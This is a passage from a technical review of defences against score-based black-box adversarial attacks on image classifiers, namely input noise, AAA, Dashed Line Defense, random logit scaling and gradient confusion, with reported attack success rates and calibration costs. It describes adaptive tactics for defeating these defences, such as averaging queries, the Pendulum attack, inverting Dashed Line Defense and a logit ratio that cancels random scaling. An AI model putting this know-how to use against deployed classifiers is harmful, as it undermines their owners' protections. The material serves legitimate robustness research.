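where v₁ and v₂ are separate noise images and ν sets their strength. If the noise changes the margin more than the step does, the result can have the wrong sign. The defence therefore works best against attacks with small trial steps, such as ZOO. An attacker can take larger steps, but these give a poorer gradient estimate. When Qin and colleagues raised the trial step of NES from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, its failure rate rose from 5.1% to 22.8%.

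The attacker can also repeat each query and average the answers. Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, so the typical error falls by a factor of √n. Suppose a step lowers the margin by 0.01, and the noise gives each reported margin a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two reported margins then has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2, or about 0.028.

| Answers averaged per image | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of a wrong decision |
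|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.009 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.02% |

Averaging a hundred answers to the same query cuts the noise tenfold, but with a fixed query budget it leaves the attacker a hundredth as many steps. Whether averaging helps depends on the attack. With 10,000 queries per ImageNet photograph, averaging ten answers raised the Square Attack's success rate from 64.7% to 82.9%, while NES's fell slightly, from 23.8% to 21.9%.

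Averaging recovers the average margin of many noisy copies of x, not the exact margin of x. Qin and colleagues argue that this limits what averaging can achieve, because their bound on the attacker's error stays above zero however many answers the attacker averages. But theirs is an upper bound, so the error could be large but doesn't have to be. Fu and colleagues make the same criticism and point out that a guarantee for the defender would need a lower bound.

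The noise also causes mistakes on unattacked images, since it can push an image near the decision boundary into the wrong class. With ν = 0.02, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet. Noise at this level gave little protection against a well-prepared attacker. When Qin and colleagues tuned the step size and the number of repeats in the attacker's favour, the Square Attack succeeded on 88.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 89.9% of ImageNet images. Combining stronger noise with adversarial training reduced these rates to 27.0% and 61.4%, but accuracy on unattacked ImageNet images was only 58.15%.

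### Making progress look like failure

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, alter the scores after classification instead, which leaves the label and the accuracy unchanged. Their defence, AAA, works on the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ, normally 6, and reverses the direction of change inside each one. If M is the true margin, the linear version reports

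R = 2τ⌊M/τ⌋ + τ − M,

where the brackets again mean rounding down. When the true margin falls from 5 to 4, the reported margin rises from 1 to 2, so the attacker rejects a useful change.

The linear version has a sharp jump wherever two intervals meet, which could reveal the trick. A second version replaces the straight lines with a smooth wave. With c for the midpoint of the interval, its usual settings give

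R = M − 4.2 sin(2π(M − c)/6).

The Square Attack, with 2,500 queries at ε = 8/255, reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0.09% when the network had no defence and to 80.59% when it used AAA-linear. An adversarially trained network kept 67.44%. Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who searched in the opposite direction or in both directions, but allowed them only 100 queries per image. These attackers reduced the linear version's accuracy to 57.31%, while the sine version kept at least 76.41%.

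With more queries, an attacker can get past both versions by changing direction whenever progress stops. In the sine version's lowest interval, the reported margin falls as the true margin drops from 6 to about 4.3, rises until the true margin reaches about 1.7, and then falls again to zero. An attacker who keeps only changes that lower the reported margin gets stuck near 4.3. Fu and colleagues tested one who starts this way but, after 23 rounds without improvement, begins to keep changes that raise the reported margin instead, then switches back after another stall.

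On RegNet-Y, this tactic cut accuracy under attack from 79.9% to 17.5% for AAA-linear and from 61.7% to 41.5% for AAA-sine. *Random Logit Scaling* describes a similar tactic, the Pendulum attack, which raised the Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine on CIFAR-10 from 45.80% to 81.42%. The average number of queries per success also rose, from 115 to 2,946, so AAA still slowed the attack.

### Dashed Line Defense

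Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense to mislead an attacker in both directions. It uses the same intervals as AAA, but each interval has two branches. If b is the bottom of the interval and r is the distance of the true margin above it, the reported margin is

- b + hτ + (1 − h)r on the upper branch
- b + hτ − hr on the lower branch.

With τ = 6 and h = 0.3, both branches start 1.8 above the bottom of the interval. As the true margin rises, the upper branch climbs to 6 and the lower one falls to 0, forming a "<" shape. The defence divides the interval into stripes 0.12 wide and alternates between the two branches from one stripe to the next. The table shows what an attacker would see under each defence.

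| True margin | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 5.37 |
| 5.0 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 0.30 |
| 4.9 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 5.23 |
| 3.1 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 0.87 |
| 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.90 |
| 2.9 | 3.10 | 3.34 | 3.83 |

An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5.1 to 5.0 sees a large improvement and keeps the change. Every better image in the same interval then appears worse, because its reported margin is above 0.30. Reversing direction helps only briefly. The attacker may move to 4.9, where the reported margin is 5.23, but only images in this interval with a higher true margin can beat that.

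Fu and colleagues prove a limit for a version that chooses the branch at random for each query, taking the upper one with probability p. Suppose the true margin starts at τ or more and every step changes it by less than s. An attacker who uses the ordinary rule then succeeds with probability at most

p^k, where k = ⌊(τ − s)/s⌋,

even with unlimited queries. The attacker has to land on the upper branch every time, since a single landing on the lower branch ends all progress. For τ = 6, p = 0.5 and s = 0.5, k is 11 and the limit is 0.05%.

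If a step can change the margin by up to 2, k is 2 and the limit rises to 25%. In the experiments, the ordinary Square Attack beat this random version on 29.8% of images with WideResNet-50. The theorem's assumptions therefore probably did not hold for many images, either because large squares changed the margin a lot in one step or because the margin started below 6.

An attacker can also exploit the random version by repeating a query until two different answers appear. The larger answer must come from the upper branch, which falls whenever the true margin falls. Fu and colleagues calculate that this takes five queries on average when p = 0.5, but the correct number is three, as for tossing a coin until both sides have come up. They recommend the version with fixed stripes, which always gives the same answer for the same image.

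An attacker who knows τ and h can undo the fixed version by working backwards from the reported margin to the true one. A reported margin more than 1.8 above the bottom of its interval must come from the upper branch, and a lower one from the lower branch. For example, a reported margin of 0.30 gives a true margin of (1.8 − 0.30) / 0.3 = 5.0. The protection therefore depends on keeping τ and h secret, and Fu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who tried to find them.

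The tests covered four tactics for the Square Attack: the ordinary rule, reversing direction after a stall, accepting worse images half of the time, and accepting them less often as the attack went on. The table shows the lowest accuracy any of the four produced on images that the undefended networks had classified correctly.

| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
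| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 46.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 53.1% | 53.8% | 73.0% |
| AAA-linear | 22.2% | 17.5% | 40.6% |
| AAA-sine | 36.8% | 41.5% | 56.3% |
| Dashed Line Defense, random | 61.3% | 66.6% | 82.2% |
| Dashed Line Defense, fixed | 60.9% | 66.3% | 81.4% |

Dashed Line Defense has the highest worst-case accuracy on all three networks. But the tactic that hurt it most, accepting worse images less and less often, also greatly weakened the Square Attack on undefended networks. A tactic designed around the defense's two branches might lower its accuracy much more. The comparison was also a weak test of input noise, because none of the four tactics averaged the answers to repeated queries.

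### Random logit scaling

*Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the logits by a random number m, which changes with every query. Any positive m keeps the classes in the same order but raises the ratio between two scores to the power m. The photograph in the first section scored 0.60 for cat, 0.25 for fox and 0.15 for dog, a margin of 0.35. With m = 0.5 the reported margin is 0.17, and with m = 2 it is 0.67. The attacker therefore sees the margin change between queries even when the image stays the same.

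With m between 0.5 and 1,000, the defence reduced the Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 43.05% on a CIFAR-10 network and to 48.52% on an ImageNet network. The successful ImageNet attacks averaged only 14 queries, so most of them probably succeeded with the initial stripes or the first large squares, which can cross the decision boundary by luck. Altering the scores can't prevent that, because the attacker has hardly used them yet.

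Averaging helped the attacker on CIFAR-10, though slowly. The Square Attack succeeded on 36.34% of images with one answer per image and on 42.53% with ten. In a separate test with 100 answers per image, it succeeded on 73.24%, using about 2,000 queries per success. However, a stateful detector could easily spot identical repeated queries.

There may be a much cheaper way around this defence. The same m multiplies every logit in an answer, so it cancels out if the attacker divides one difference between logits by another. For the cat photograph, the attacker can calculate

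log(0.60/0.25) / log(0.60/0.15) = 0.63,

and the altered scores give the same result for any m. This ratio reaches zero when the runner-up draws level with the top class, just as the margin does. An attacker who receives precise scores for at least three classes could use it to measure progress without repeating any queries. *Random Logit Scaling* tests averaging but not this approach.

### Gradient confusion

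Javeri and colleagues propose a defence called gradient confusion. It uses the network's true gradients, which the provider can compute, to look for scores that would make the attacker's estimated gradient point as far as possible from the true one. The altered scores must keep the same label, and their total change is limited. The same image always gets the same scores, so the attacker can't average out the changes by repeating a query. The extra calculation makes each answer about 15% slower.

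Their theorem concerns an attacker who tries small steps in random directions. If the gradient implied by the altered scores differs from the true one by an angle θ, the probability of a wrong decision is at least about θ/180°. At 90°, the attacker does no better than chance. During Square Attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed around 25° to 28° under gradient confusion and 8° to 10° under AAA. By this formula, about 15% of small-step decisions would be wrong under gradient confusion and 5% under AAA. Most decisions would still be right, so the theorem explains why attacks slow down but doesn't rule out their success.

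With 1,000 queries per image, the Square Attack succeeded on 30.71% of CIFAR-10 images against gradient confusion, 43.41% against AAA-sine and 47.31% against random logit scaling. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, the attack succeeded less often against AAA-sine (26.74%) than against gradient confusion (33.83%). Javeri and colleagues then gave the attacker two adaptive tactics on ViT-B/16. The table shows the attack success rates.

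| Defence | Averaging ten answers | Pendulum attack |
|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.94% | 40.53% |
| Random logit scaling | 36.19% | 23.55% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.04% | 30.12% |

They rank the defences by the more successful tactic, which puts gradient confusion first with 30.12%. But the ordinary Square Attack had already succeeded on more images on the same network, so the worst case is 33.83%. With 1,000 images, the gap between that and the 36.19% for random logit scaling could be due to chance.

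How these defences rank remains unsettled because each group chose the attacks for its own comparison. Averaging and the Pendulum attack target random defences and AAA, but Javeri and colleagues tested no tactic designed specifically for gradient confusion and left out Dashed Line Defense. AmirMahdi Sadeghzadeh worked on both random logit scaling and gradient confusion. AAA-sine also looked safe in its designers' adaptive tests, but not in later tests by other groups, which allowed more queries and more changes of direction.

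### Attackers who ignore the scores

AAA, Dashed Line Defense, random logit scaling and gradient confusion all keep the predicted label, so they have no effect on label-only attacks. Input noise is a partial exception because it sometimes changes the label near the decision boundary. Examples transferred from a substitute model also work as before if the attacker doesn't use the scores to refine them.

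Chen and colleagues considered this a minor gap because label-only attacks needed thousands of queries, but Sign Flip needed only about 200 on CIFAR-10 in the BlackboxBench tests. An attacker who suspects that the scores are false can switch to such an attack. Altering the scores therefore can't make a classifier safer than returning labels alone would. Its only advantage is that customers still receive scores, which matters only if the scores remain useful.

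### The cost to honest users

A well-calibrated classifier is right on, for example, 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. AAA also adjusts the logits to correct the confidence, and AAA-linear reduced this error from 3.52% to 2.46% on CIFAR-10. Random logit scaling increased the error on another network, from 2.68% to 4.01% with m up to 10 and to 4.48% with m up to 1,000.

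The calibration error of 4.48% almost equals that network's error rate of 4.47%, as it would for a classifier that always reported 100% confidence. Confidence is this high because about 99% of the multipliers between 0.5 and 1,000 are above 10, and with m = 10 the cat photograph already scores 99.98%. A customer who receives these probabilities learns little more than the label. *Random Logit Scaling* acknowledges that distorted scores can be harmful in medicine and in detecting inputs unlike the training data, where users rely on the gap between the top two classes.

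Dashed Line Defense can give very different scores to nearly identical images. If only two classes are plausible, true margins of 5.1 and 5.0 both correspond to a confidence of about 99%. The defense reports these margins as 5.37 and 0.30, which correspond to 99.5% and 57%. A hospital that sent uncertain scans to a doctor would then send only the second, for no medical reason. Fu and colleagues limit the change in the margin to τ, but they don't measure calibration.

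Gradient confusion changed the scores most in the tests by Javeri and colleagues. Over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the absolute changes in an image's scores added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random logit scaling, 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for input noise. Gradient confusion's average was above its intended limit of 0.5, probably because the defence rescaled the scores afterwards to add up to 1. A total of 0.58 means that 29 percentage points of probability moved from some classes to others, enough to change many decisions that depend on a fixed confidence threshold.
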